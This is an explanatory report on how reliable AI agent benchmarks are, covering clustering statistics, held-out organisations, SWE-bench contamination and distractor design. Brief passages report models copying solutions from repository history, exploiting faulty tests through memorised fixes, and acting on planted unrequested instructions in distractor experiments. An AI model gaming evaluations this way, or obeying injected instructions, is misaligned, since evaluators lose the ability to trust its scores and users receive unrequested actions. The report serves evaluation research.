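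*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory, which divides the variation in scores among models, tasks, harnesses and benchmarks, to 22 agent benchmarks. Its measure of reliability is the share of variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. In the paper's main set of nine benchmarks, each with only two or three harnesses, even an infinite number of further tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The paper did not study organisations, but the same arithmetic applies to them, so adding tasks reduces only the part of the uncertainty that comes from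 tasks.

### ICCs in tests of agents and models

The invented ICC of 0.044 is close to the median of 0.034 that *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports for 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs from 12 code repositories. A small mathematics model had an ICC of 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, where many arithmetic problems are variants of one template.

Other agent studies have ICCs between these or below them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of coding sessions, found repository ICCs of 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153 for its measures of divergence, omission and repair. *OpenGameEval* (2026) has 84 programming tasks set in 11 shared game scenes, and its ICC averaged zero across 13 models.

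| Group | Measure | ICC | Design effect at 60 per group | Effective number out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, GSM-Symbolic | Problem solved | 0.74 | 45 | 4 |
| Repositories, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* | Divergence | 0.155 | 10 | 18 |
| Repositories, SWE-bench Verified | Task solved | 0.034 | 3 | 60 |
| Game scenes, *OpenGameEval* | Task solved | 0.00 | 1 | 180 |

None of these groups is a company, but they show that a builder can't assume either a large correction or none. *OpenGameEval* checked its intervals by resampling whole scenes, and the clustered standard errors were only 6% larger on average, which is a good reason to keep the simpler analysis there. But with 11 scenes, the ICC estimate is also rough.

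An ICC is also specific to one system on one benchmark. Among the SWE-bench submissions, the middle 90% of ICCs ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. When Qiu adjusted for how hard each task was for the other systems, the median ICC fell to 0.012, so much of the difference between repositories came from some having harder tasks. The same could happen in a workflow benchmark if one company's staff suggested harder tasks.

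Some papers on agents use the term ICC for something else. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses it to compare differences between tasks with differences between repeated attempts at the same task. A high value there means that the agent behaves consistently across attempts, and does not measure anything about companies.

### Estimating differences between firms from two or three of them

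The ICC is the least certain number in the worked example. A standard interval for it runs from 0 to about 0.7, so the effective number of tasks could be anywhere from 180 down to 4. With two firms instead of three, the t multiplier rises from 4.30 to 12.7, and with one firm it is impossible to calculate an interval for the score.

Luck can also make the t interval too narrow. If the three firms had scored 61%, 60% and 59%, the same method would give ±2.5 points, although the choice of tasks alone produces an uncertainty of ±7 points. With 60 tasks each, even firms with identical underlying pass rates would normally differ by more than these three do. When the firm-based interval is narrower than the task-based one, the team should report the wider one and avoid concluding that firms are all alike.

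Confidence intervals from a cluster bootstrap are unreliable when a sample contains only a few groups. The method repeatedly redraws whole groups at random and measures how much the average changes. Qiu tested it on selections of 40 SWE-bench tasks and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the system's score on all 500. It did so 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. With one repository, every redraw returns that same repository, so the estimated variation between repositories is zero.

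The method that worked took the ICC from outside the sample. Qiu estimated it from ten other systems' published results, then multiplied the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage returned to 94% or 95%, and using three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten. For the three firms, a trustworthy outside ICC of 0.044 would justify ±14 points instead of ±30. If the outside value could be anything from 0.007 to 0.073, as on SWE-bench, the interval would be between ±9 and ±16. This method is harder to apply to workflow benchmarks. The earlier systems had attempted the same 500 tasks, so Qiu could measure differences between the same repositories that the final score covered, but nobody has comparable results for companies that have never been in a benchmark.

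Bayesian methods also use outside information through a prior, which describes what values are plausible before we see the results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with grouped questions. Both the simple intervals and Miller's clustered ones were too narrow. A Bayesian model that gives each group its own pass rate was the only method whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should at every test size.

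Its default prior, however, would be a poor choice for the three firms. In the model, the ICC equals 1/(1 + d), where d describes how similar the groups are, and the prior for d implies a less than one in a hundred million chance that the ICC is below 0.05. That prior suits groups that differ enormously, and Bowyer and colleagues drew their simulated data from it. Three firms provide too little data to outweigh it. Analysts who use the method should choose a prior that fits what is known about firms, try at least one other, and publish the results from each.

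Such models improve the estimates for individual firms through partial pooling, which moves each firm's score toward the overall average, and moves it further when the firm has few tasks. In the example, B/(B + W/m), or 73%, of a firm's deviation from that average remains. The first firm's 72% becomes 69% and the third's 48% becomes 51%. A firm that scored 90% on only ten tasks would drop to about 69%, which sensibly guards against choosing a "best" firm by luck. *DEPART* (2026) uses the same idea to compare seven models across 54 languages, many with little data.

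For a fourth firm with no tasks in the benchmark, partial pooling can only predict the overall average, with an interval that depends on B, which is poorly known. The software will always report an estimate of B, but with three firms much of it comes from the prior. Hardy and colleagues say of their own models that such priors can produce estimates where the data are weak but can't make up for missing connections in the data.

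### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Buyers often need to know which of two systems is better, and a small benchmark can show that more precisely. A badly organised firm tends to lower both systems' scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between them. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the two systems' scores on each question. If the systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference.

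Suppose a second system completes 70% of the same 180 tasks. It succeeds on 27 that the first failed and fails on 9 that the first completed, a net gain of 18 tasks, or 10 points. The interval around that gain is ±10 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated, but ±6 points if it is calculated from the paired differences. With the paired interval, the team can have some confidence that the second system is better on these three firms' tasks.

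To extend that to other firms, the team has to look at how the gain varies between firms. If the gains are 15, 10 and 5 points, their standard deviation is 5 and the t interval for the mean gain is 10 ± 12 points, which includes zero. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) averages the paired differences within each task, then applies the t distribution to the task averages. A workflow benchmark can do the same with organisations in place of tasks.

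*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one random-effects model can reproduce Miller's paired and clustered formulas and extend them to many systems, if the analyst specifies the random effects correctly. A common mistake is to let firms differ in overall difficulty but assume that the gap between two systems is the same at every firm. Barr and colleagues found that the equivalent mistake in psychology can produce "catastrophically high" rates of false positives.

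Even paired comparisons need a fair number of tasks. With 84 tasks and 16 attempts at each, *OpenGameEval* could reliably detect a difference of 9.2 points between a typical pair of models. Rankings can also change from one benchmark to the next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, compared the rankings of eight systems on two benchmarks for speeding up code, one drawn from ten repositories and the other from nine. The two leaderboards disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 pairs. Differences in the scoring rules explain part of this, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the repositories.

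### Organisations that nobody drew at random

All of these intervals assume that the organisations are a random sample of the group the claim covers. None of the eight workflow benchmarks compared earlier met that condition. Firms take part because they know the builders, already use AI agents, or have records clean enough to share. If such firms are easier for a system than most, the average is too high, the interval is centred on the wrong value, and even ±30 understates the uncertainty.

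Adding more volunteer firms would make this worse in one respect, because the interval would narrow while any error from relying on volunteers remained. With a hundred firms and 60 tasks each, the interval for the average would shrink to about ±2. Qiu measured a small version of the problem on SWE-bench. Giving every eligible repository the same chance of selection, regardless of its size, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points compared with all 500 tasks. Qiu could remove most of this error by adjusting for task difficulty because the full set of tasks was available for comparison.

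A workflow team rarely has that, but it can compare its firms with the intended group on known traits such as size, country and software, and reweight the scores if the groups overlap enough. If the benchmark includes no small firms, reweighting can't represent them, and the team should narrow its claim to exclude them.

It is also unclear how many independent organisations a set of invented companies amounts to. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by the similarity of their text and finds that counting every prompt as independent overstates the effective number of independent prompts. A builder could apply the same check to generated company files. It would catch companies whose files read alike, but perhaps not a habit shared by all of them, such as records that never contradict each other. DRFLOW's fifty companies were generated with one model and one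 set of prompts. They are a sample of fifty for claims about other companies generated the same way, but the spread of their scores can't show how widely scores would vary among real companies.

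## Testing on organisations and codebases that were left out

To find out whether a tuned system's gains hold at an organisation that played no part in the tuning, a team has to leave one organisation out, tune on the rest, and test on the one left out. A confidence interval can't show this, though it does extend a result to other organisations of the same kind. Most of the evidence so far comes from coding benchmarks, where each codebase, or repository, counts as an organisation.

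### Choosing what to leave out

Benchmark builders can hold out single tasks, whole workflows, organisations, software products or domains. Anything they don't hold out appears in both development and testing, so the test can't show whether the system relies on it.

| Left out of tuning | Insurance example | What a good score supports | What stays familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 20 of the 60 claims at each insurer | The gain isn't limited to claims already seen | The insurers, their rules and the protocol |
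| Workflows | All complaints, after tuning on payments | The system can do other work at the same firms | The firms' records and software |
| Organisations | One insurer | The system can do the same work under another firm's rules | The kind of work and the protocol |
| Software | Every insurer that uses one claims system | The system can cope with new tools and record layouts | The kind of work |
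| Domains | All insurers, after tuning on banks | The ability isn't specific to one industry | General office habits and the protocol |

Testing on held-out tasks is the easiest option, but it doesn't detect shortcuts that work across the whole benchmark. These shortcuts work on every task that the same builders prepared in the same way, including tasks from a left-out organisation.

Leaving out an organisation can also mean leaving out its software. If the insurer left out is the only one that uses a certain claims system, a low score on its tasks could be due to the firm or to the software. The team would need a second firm with the same software to find out which.

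### The procedure, and what to do with three organisations

Leave-one-organisation-out testing gives every organisation a turn as the new one:

1. Merge organisations that aren't really separate, such as two subsidiaries that share a claims manual.
2. Choose one organisation and lock away all its material, including past results and any examples from it that appear in prompts.
3. Go back to the untuned system and repeat the whole tuning process on the other organisations. This includes choosing the model, setting search limits and rewriting instructions.
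4. Freeze the tuned system. Run it and the untuned one on the left-out organisation, with identical settings and several attempts per task.
5. Run both on held-out tasks from the organisations used for tuning.
6. Start again from step 2 with the next organisation.
7. Report each organisation's result, then an average that gives every organisation equal weight.

The third step takes the most work and is the easiest to skip. A team that tunes once on all three insurers and then scores each one separately hasn't left any of them out. An engineer who learned about the third insurer's second signature in one round will also still know about it in the next. To avoid this, a different engineer can do the tuning in each round, or a program can do it.

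Each round also produces a different tuned system, so the average score measures the tuning process rather than any one product. If the team then tunes on all three insurers and ships the result, no left-out insurer remains to test that version on.

Here are invented results for three insurers, in percentage points gained over the untuned system.

| Insurer left out | Gain at the two insurers used for tuning | Gain at the left-out insurer | Difference |
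|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| B | 22 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 18 | −2 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 6 | 14 |

With the t multiplier of 4.30 for three firms, the average gain at a left-out insurer is 6 ± 18 points, and the average difference is 14 ± 13. The team can't tell whether its tuning helps at new insurers in general, but it has some evidence that the tuning helps less there than at the insurers it used. Both intervals are approximate because any two rounds share an insurer in the tuning set, so the rounds aren't independent.

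Three firms are also too few to give convincing evidence that tuning helps, even if scores rise at all three. If tuning made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all three would rise one time in eight. With five firms, all five would rise one time in 32.

A team with three insurers should therefore publish the three results separately and investigate the worst one. By investigating Insurer C's result, the team may find the rule about second signatures. The team shouldn't use scores from the left-out insurers to choose between tuned versions, because that would be tuning too. It could instead tune on one insurer, choose a version on the second and test on the third, repeating this in all six orders. Each version would then be tuned on only one insurer.

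Recruiting a fourth firm for a single final test may be a better use of the effort. With only 20 tasks, the confidence interval for that firm's pass rate would be wide, at about ±22 points, but a fall from 80% to 50% would still be noticeable.

### What can cause a fall at a new organisation

In the earlier insurance example, a tuned system scored 80% at three insurers and 50% at a fourth. Suppose the untuned version scores 55% and 40%. It also does worse at the fourth insurer, by 15 points, so about half of the tuned system's 30-point fall comes from harder tasks. The other half comes from gains that didn't carry over, since tuning added 25 points at the first three insurers but only 10 at the fourth. This calculation assumes that a percentage point represents the same amount of progress at every level, which becomes unreliable close to 0% or 100%.

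Comparison with the untuned version can't rule out memorisation either, because its model may have seen a benchmark's public files during its original training. Each possible cause therefore needs a separate comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Run an untuned system, or experienced staff, on both sets |
| Memorised material | Change names and layout but keep the task, or use tasks written after the model's release |
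| A different workflow | Test new work at a familiar organisation, and familiar work at a new one |
| Stricter or faulty scoring | Have the same reviewers audit both sets |
| A different harness or time limit | Rerun both sets with identical settings |

### Counting the repositories in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives a description of a reported problem and the code as it stood before the repair, then writes a patch (a change to the code). It passes if tests that used to fail now succeed and no other test breaks. For the Verified version, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

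Three repositories supply 70% of those 500 tasks. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, count 231 from Django (a framework for building websites), 75 from SymPy (a mathematics library) and 44 from Sphinx (a tool for producing documentation). The full set of 2,294 tasks is similarly skewed, with 37% from Django and 17% from SymPy, according to the counts in Willison (2026), *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

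The effective number of repositories is 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares, so twelve repositories with equal shares would give 12. Here the three largest contribute 0.462² + 0.150² + 0.088² = 0.244 to the sum, and the other nine, which share 150 tasks, add at most 0.024. With the actual shares, the effective number is about 3.9.

The sum of squared shares also appears in the variance of the overall score. If pass rates differ between repositories with variance B, those differences contribute B times this sum, which is B/3.9 here and would be B/12 if the shares were equal. SWE-bench Verified therefore averages out differences between repositories about as well as a benchmark with four repositories of equal size. A harness change that adds 20 points on Django alone raises the overall score by 9.2 points, while one that adds 20 points on each of the nine smallest repositories raises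 it by only 6.

The effective number measures only how evenly the tasks are spread across the repositories, not how varied the repositories are. All 12 are popular open-source Python projects, so even if the tasks were split equally, a bank could infer little from the scores about performance on its own accounting code.

### Different work in the same codebase

A model that improved on SWE-bench Verified by becoming a better programmer should also do better on other work in Django, the source of nearly half the benchmark's tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested this prediction in August 2026 (*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*). In the terms of the first table, they held out workflows and kept the organisation the same.

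Shibaev and colleagues took one version of Django and built three tests from its methods, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. In the generation test, a model writes a method from a description. In the completion test, it writes the second half of a method, and in the repair test, it finds and fixes a broken method using an error report. Each test has 359 methods, and an answer counts as correct if it passes Django's own test suite. The models answered in one attempt, without an agent harness. Shibaev and colleagues also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles.

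The main comparison covers seven public models that other teams had fine-tuned (trained further) on records of agents resolving software issues. The table gives each model's change from its base model, in percentage points.

| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
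| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

All seven models gained heavily on SWE-bench, but 18 of their 28 other results fell. Some of these drops reflect formatting errors rather than worse programming, because OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes didn't follow the required output format, for instance by wrapping code in tags that the scoring program couldn't read. Without these two models, 11 results fell and 9 rose, which looks more like no general change than like damage. Six of the seven models improved slightly on the generation test, but this is weak evidence of a real gain, since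 each score is based on 359 methods and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the seven comparisons share the same methods and only three base models.

In a smaller experiment, reported in an appendix, Shibaev and colleagues repeated the generation test inside SWE-agent, the harness that had produced the training records for two of the models, with a limit of ten steps. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 8.6%, down from 64.1% when it answered directly, while its fine-tuned version scored 39.6%. The base model could evidently write the methods but couldn't operate the harness. Much of the 33-point gain on SWE-bench may therefore come from learning to search, edit and submit through SWE-agent. That skill transferred to a new kind of task and is useful to anyone who will run the model in that harness. But even with 75 steps, the fine-tuned model scored 63.5%, about the same as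 the base model answering directly.

Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two base models on each of the three Django tasks, training on methods from unrelated parts of the code. All six fine-tuned models improved on the task they were trained for, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. On the other tasks, they improved in 5 comparisons and declined in 13. The codebase was the same throughout, so familiarity with it wasn't enough for the gains to transfer between tasks.

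These are fairly small open models from before 2026, each with narrow extra training. Shibaev and colleagues accept that stronger general models tend to be better at most coding tasks. Their results mainly undermine the claim that a rise in a specialised model's SWE-bench score shows it has become better at programming.

### The same work in different codebases

*SERA* comes close to the reverse experiment, since it trains a model on data from 121 codebases and tests it on the repositories of SWE-bench Verified. To produce the training data, a stronger "teacher" model changes a randomly chosen function, describes the change, and then tries to reproduce it from that description alone. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen 3-32B on records of this process, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 49.5%.

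This is a substantial transfer, and it is consistent with the Django study if we account for the workflow. In both SERA's training and test tasks, an agent turns a written description into a patch. The teacher also received an example from SWE-bench Verified to imitate when writing the practice descriptions, so the student learned from text in the benchmark's style. The gain carried over to new problems but may not carry over to another protocol.

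Knowledge of the particular codebase still helped. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 8,000 records from Django alone solved 52.2% of the Django tasks, about the same as its teacher's 51.2%. Training on even 16,000 general records, with none from Django, didn't match the teacher. The difference between training only on Django records and training only on general ones was already statistically significant at 1,500 records.

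Shen and colleagues kept the benchmark's issues and their solutions out of this training data. But they took the data from five snapshots of Django spread across the years the benchmark covers, and a later snapshot can contain the repaired code for an earlier task. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having seen the fixes. A company that specialises a model on its own code could check for this by training only on snapshots older than every test task.

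### Testing for memorised code

The repositories in SWE-bench are public, so a model may have memorised the code, the reported problems or the fixes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how much this matters by disguising the repositories. Their program renames files, functions and classes (Django's QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite, for example) and translates the agent's commands back so that the original code still runs. It also rewords the problem, reorders definitions and rewrites code near the fault. The researchers kept a reordered or rewritten version only if the fault was still there and everything that had worked before still did.

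GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. New names alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the problem lowered them by at most 2 points.

Memory isn't the only explanation, since disguised code could be harder to follow even for someone who had never seen the original. Chen and colleagues therefore disguised 110 newer tasks, all created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. That model solved 17.27% of them, or 19 tasks, with or without the disguise. The comparison can be written as

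effect of familiarity = (fall on old tasks) − (fall on new tasks),

which here is 11.2 − 0 = 11.2 points.

This is the right design, but the control is small. On the old tasks, the disguise removed 24% of the model's successes. The same proportional loss on the new tasks would be four or five of 19 successes, and ordinary variation between runs could hide it. The number of steps is stronger evidence. The disguise made GPT-5.4-mini take 76% more steps on the old tasks but only 8% more on the new ones. On one Django problem, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

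The gap between 46.8% on the old tasks and 17.3% on the new ones is less reliable evidence, because it could come from memory, harder problems or both. Only the disguised versions help to separate the two causes.

### How faulty tests reward memory

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because an audit had found faulty tasks. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

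The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns, while a judge model recorded any details they could only have known from memory. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. This doesn't prove that they used their memory during the test, but GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written. In one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only, and the model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1.

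A system without that memory can write a correct repair and still fail such a task. If a new organisation's tasks have better tests, the contaminated system loses this advantage, so how far its score falls depends on the tests as well as on the memory.

Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and used them to recheck 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. If a left-out organisation had equally thorough tests, an agent's score could fall by about 17 points there even if the work were no harder and the agent had memorised nothing.

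### Older and newer repositories in SWE-QA

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 48 questions about each of 15 Python repositories. Twelve of the repositories came from SWE-bench and three from SWE-bench-Live, a later benchmark of more recent issues. Six models answered the questions in the OpenHands harness, and another model marked the answers out of 100. The average score was 68.59 on the SWE-bench repositories and 64.98 on the SWE-bench-Live ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that the 3.61-point gap may reflect less leakage of the newer repositories into training data.

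Their results for individual repositories make this hard to establish. Scores on the older repositories range from 62.01 for Pylint to 75.42 for Flask, and all three newer ones fall within that range. There are 455 ways to choose three repositories from the 15, and 32 of them (7%) give an average at least as low as the newer group's. All six models scored lower on the newer group, but they were tested on the same three repositories, so these are not six independent results. "Newer" is also a loose label, since two of the three, Conan and Streamlink, have been public for about a decade.

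Chen and colleagues later disguised these same three repositories. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 4.64 points and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's by 0.55. GPT-5.4-mini may have scored lower because it was already familiar with this newer group and the disguise removed that advantage. Another possible explanation is that the new names were less helpful, in which case the drop doesn't measure memory. Testing a larger set of repositories created after the models' training would help to decide between the two.

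### Public and private code in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro comes closest to a test on real companies that were left out. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks in three sets: 731 public tasks from open-source repositories, 276 private tasks from startups' own code, and 858 held-out tasks from open-source repositories. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the public tasks come from 11 repositories, the private ones from 18, and the held-out ones from 12.

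In the first results, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Later models score much higher on both. The private scores below are Scale's, as reproduced by Morph and Wombatech. Morph read the private leaderboard on September 14, 2026 and gives the scores for Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.4. Wombatech gives the scores for the other two models as of June.

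| Model | Public code | Private code | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

All four ran in the same harness, mini-swe-agent. Older entries need more careful comparison. The public leaderboard now gives GPT-5 a score of 41.8%, from a run with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Comparing that with its private score of 14.9% suggests a drop of 27 points, but the first results showed a drop of only 8 points. To avoid such mismatches, Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* runs every model in one harness with the same setup.

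A real fall is likely, but its size is quite uncertain. Treating every task as independent gives a fall of 10 ± 7 points for Muse Spark 1.1. Allowing for correlated results within a repository widens the interval to ±10 points if the intraclass correlation is 0.034, the median for SWE-bench Verified, and to ±13 if it is 0.1. The higher correlation is plausible because Scale Labs found success rates below 10% for every model on some public repositories and above 50% for certain models on others. The other three models add little certainty because they were tested on the same repositories.

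Much of the progress carried over to private code. The best private score rose from 17.8% to 51.5%, so the gains since 2025 can't all come from familiarity with the public repositories. A new harness and higher limits account for some of the rise, though. Muse Spark 1.1 leads both lists. The other three models are in reverse order on private code, but their private scores are so close that this may be chance.

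The reason for the fall is harder to establish. Scale chose open-source code under licences that discourage its use in training, but the public tasks have other problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after reviews judged 200 or 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, depending on the review. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable as written, some because the tests require exact class names that a system could only guess or remember.

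The top public score had meanwhile reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks passed. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the 587 were broken. Some of those tasks have weak tests that accept incomplete repairs, and on others a system may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Some models also found the answers in the test environment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

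OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks. If the private tasks have more faults, or fewer faults that a system can exploit, part of the fall in scores comes from how the tasks are scored. The startups' code may also be harder to work with.

Scale could already make a better comparison with its 858 held-out tasks. Like the public tasks, they come from open-source code, but Scale has never published them. If models did worse on them than on the public tasks, exposure to the published tasks would be a likely cause. If models did equally well on both sets and worse only on the startups' code, the cause would more likely be something about private code, such as its unfamiliarity or difficulty. Scale does not include results for the held-out set on its public leaderboards.

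## Checking the distractors for patterns that give the answer away

Testing on a left-out organisation won't reveal a shortcut that works on every task in the benchmark. To find one, a team has to check whether anything besides content separates the distractors from the evidence. Builders can do most of this checking before testing any system, and most of it takes little effort.

### Six kinds of distractor

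Each way of making distractors tends to leave its own patterns in them, which would let a system recognise a distractor without understanding the work.

| Kind | How builders get it | Trace it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Random material | They copy documents or chats from an unrelated collection | A different topic, vocabulary or file format |
| Near-miss documents | They ask a language model for text that resembles the evidence | The model's habits of length and phrasing |
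| Records of similar cases | They copy or invent another customer's file | Names and reference numbers from outside the case |
| Superseded versions | They keep old policies, offers or projects, or write new ones to look old | Earlier dates and lower file numbers |
| Unneeded tools | They add functions that the task doesn't require | Tools that are never right in any task |
| Wrong answer options | They alter the right answer or ask a model for alternatives | Real text in the right option only |

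Some of these traces also occur in real work. An old policy has an earlier date than its replacement, for example, so checking dates is sensible anywhere. One test is whether a rule based on the trace would help a new employee at another company. "Prefer the policy with the later date" usually would, but "ignore any file numbered above 20" wouldn't.

### How the mix changes the score

Distractors that fit the task are harder to resist than ones that don't. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) adapted 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. They moved a necessary detail from the user's request to a cue in a file or message that the agent would probably read. They placed an unrelated instruction, such as saving the computer's kernel version to a file, next to the cue as a distractor. They then measured resistance, which is how often an agent that saw the distractor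 didn't act on it.

MiniMax-M2.7 resisted generic distractors 88% of the time, distractors that matched the surrounding files 68% of the time, and distractors that suited the particular task 50% of the time. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. Placing a useful cue alongside the distractor raised compliance by 9 to 19 percentage points.

Only two models took part in that experiment, but the main test shows how much distractors can affect a ranking. GPT-5.5 completed 62% of the adapted tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 56%. But GPT-5.5 resisted only 27% of the distractors it saw, while Opus 4.7 resisted 94%. GPT-5.5 therefore ranks slightly ahead if the scorer ignores unrequested actions, but far behind if it penalises them.

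In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared random and near-miss material by adding each to 11 existing tests. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 77.8 with no distractors, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random chat history, and 48.0 with near-miss text, which a model had written to resemble the question. The order wasn't the same on every test. On questions about a model's survival instinct, the random chat lowered Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7, while the near-miss text lowered it only to 82.5.

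These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The study's averages are harmonic means, which one very low score can drag down. The largest reported fall, 81% for a small DeepSeek model, is only 45% by the ordinary average. In the results table, Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias comes from near-miss text, and random documents lowered its score by only 4 points, although the study's text says random distractors caused the fall.

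Even among near-miss documents, some mislead far more often than others. In a forecasting benchmark described by Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Dr-CiK*, an agent sees a series of past measurements and searches a shared collection of documents for information that helps to predict the next ones. The distractors come in five classes:

- Irrelevant details about the right subject and period.
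- A plausible cause that affects some other variable.
- The right story, but about a different entity and implying a different future.
- The right story, but for the wrong period.
- A "counterfactual history", which describes a past trend that the measurements contradict.

The five classes of distractor were about equally common in the collection, but counterfactual histories dominated the distractors that agents retrieved. To reject a counterfactual history, an agent has to compare its text with the numbers, and the agents apparently seldom did. The best of the five agents avoided 42.3% of distractors, and the others avoided between 21.0% and 28.8%. One forecaster's error rose from 0.341 with no documents to 0.649 with the material that one of the agents had gathered.

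Tang and colleagues also ran agents on the original contexts from an earlier benchmark, where relevant text could be identified by topic alone. The agents recovered nearly all the evidence. A benchmark with only off-topic distractors would therefore have made this kind of search look almost solved.

Adding distractors doesn't always make a test harder. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, gave four models 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. The success rate was 83% when the models were shown all 100 tools and 99% when they were shown only the one needed next. It fell to 61% when a keyword filter picked the five tools whose descriptions best matched the request. Part of that low score comes from the filter sometimes leaving out the tool the model needed. The rest probably comes from confusion between related tools, such as one that creates a calendar event and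 one that updates it.

In *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a coordinating model delegates questions about industrial equipment to specialised agents. Adding ten unneeded agents, including one for password resets and one for holiday policy, changed seven models' completion rates by between −5 and +3 points over 99 tasks, with three models improving. Changes of that size could easily be chance, and the coordinating model is unlikely to send a question about a chiller to an agent for password resets.

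A score "with distractors" is hard to interpret unless the benchmark's builders publish how many distractors of each kind they used and how systems did on each kind. A system tuned on one mix of distractors may not handle other mixes.

### Traces in published benchmarks

The descriptions of these benchmarks already include several patterns that could help give the answer away. For example, Mavali and colleagues put a unique marker, such as TAB-8f3a, in every cue and every distractor so that they can check what an agent has seen. If all the markers start with the same letters, a tuned harness could search for those letters, find both planted passages, and then only have to choose between them.

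Suresh Babu and Iyer's tool registry includes distractors for finance, payments and security, but none of the tasks concerns those areas. A harness could permanently hide these tools without lowering its score. The same shortcut would fail badly in an accounts department, which needs the finance and payment tools.

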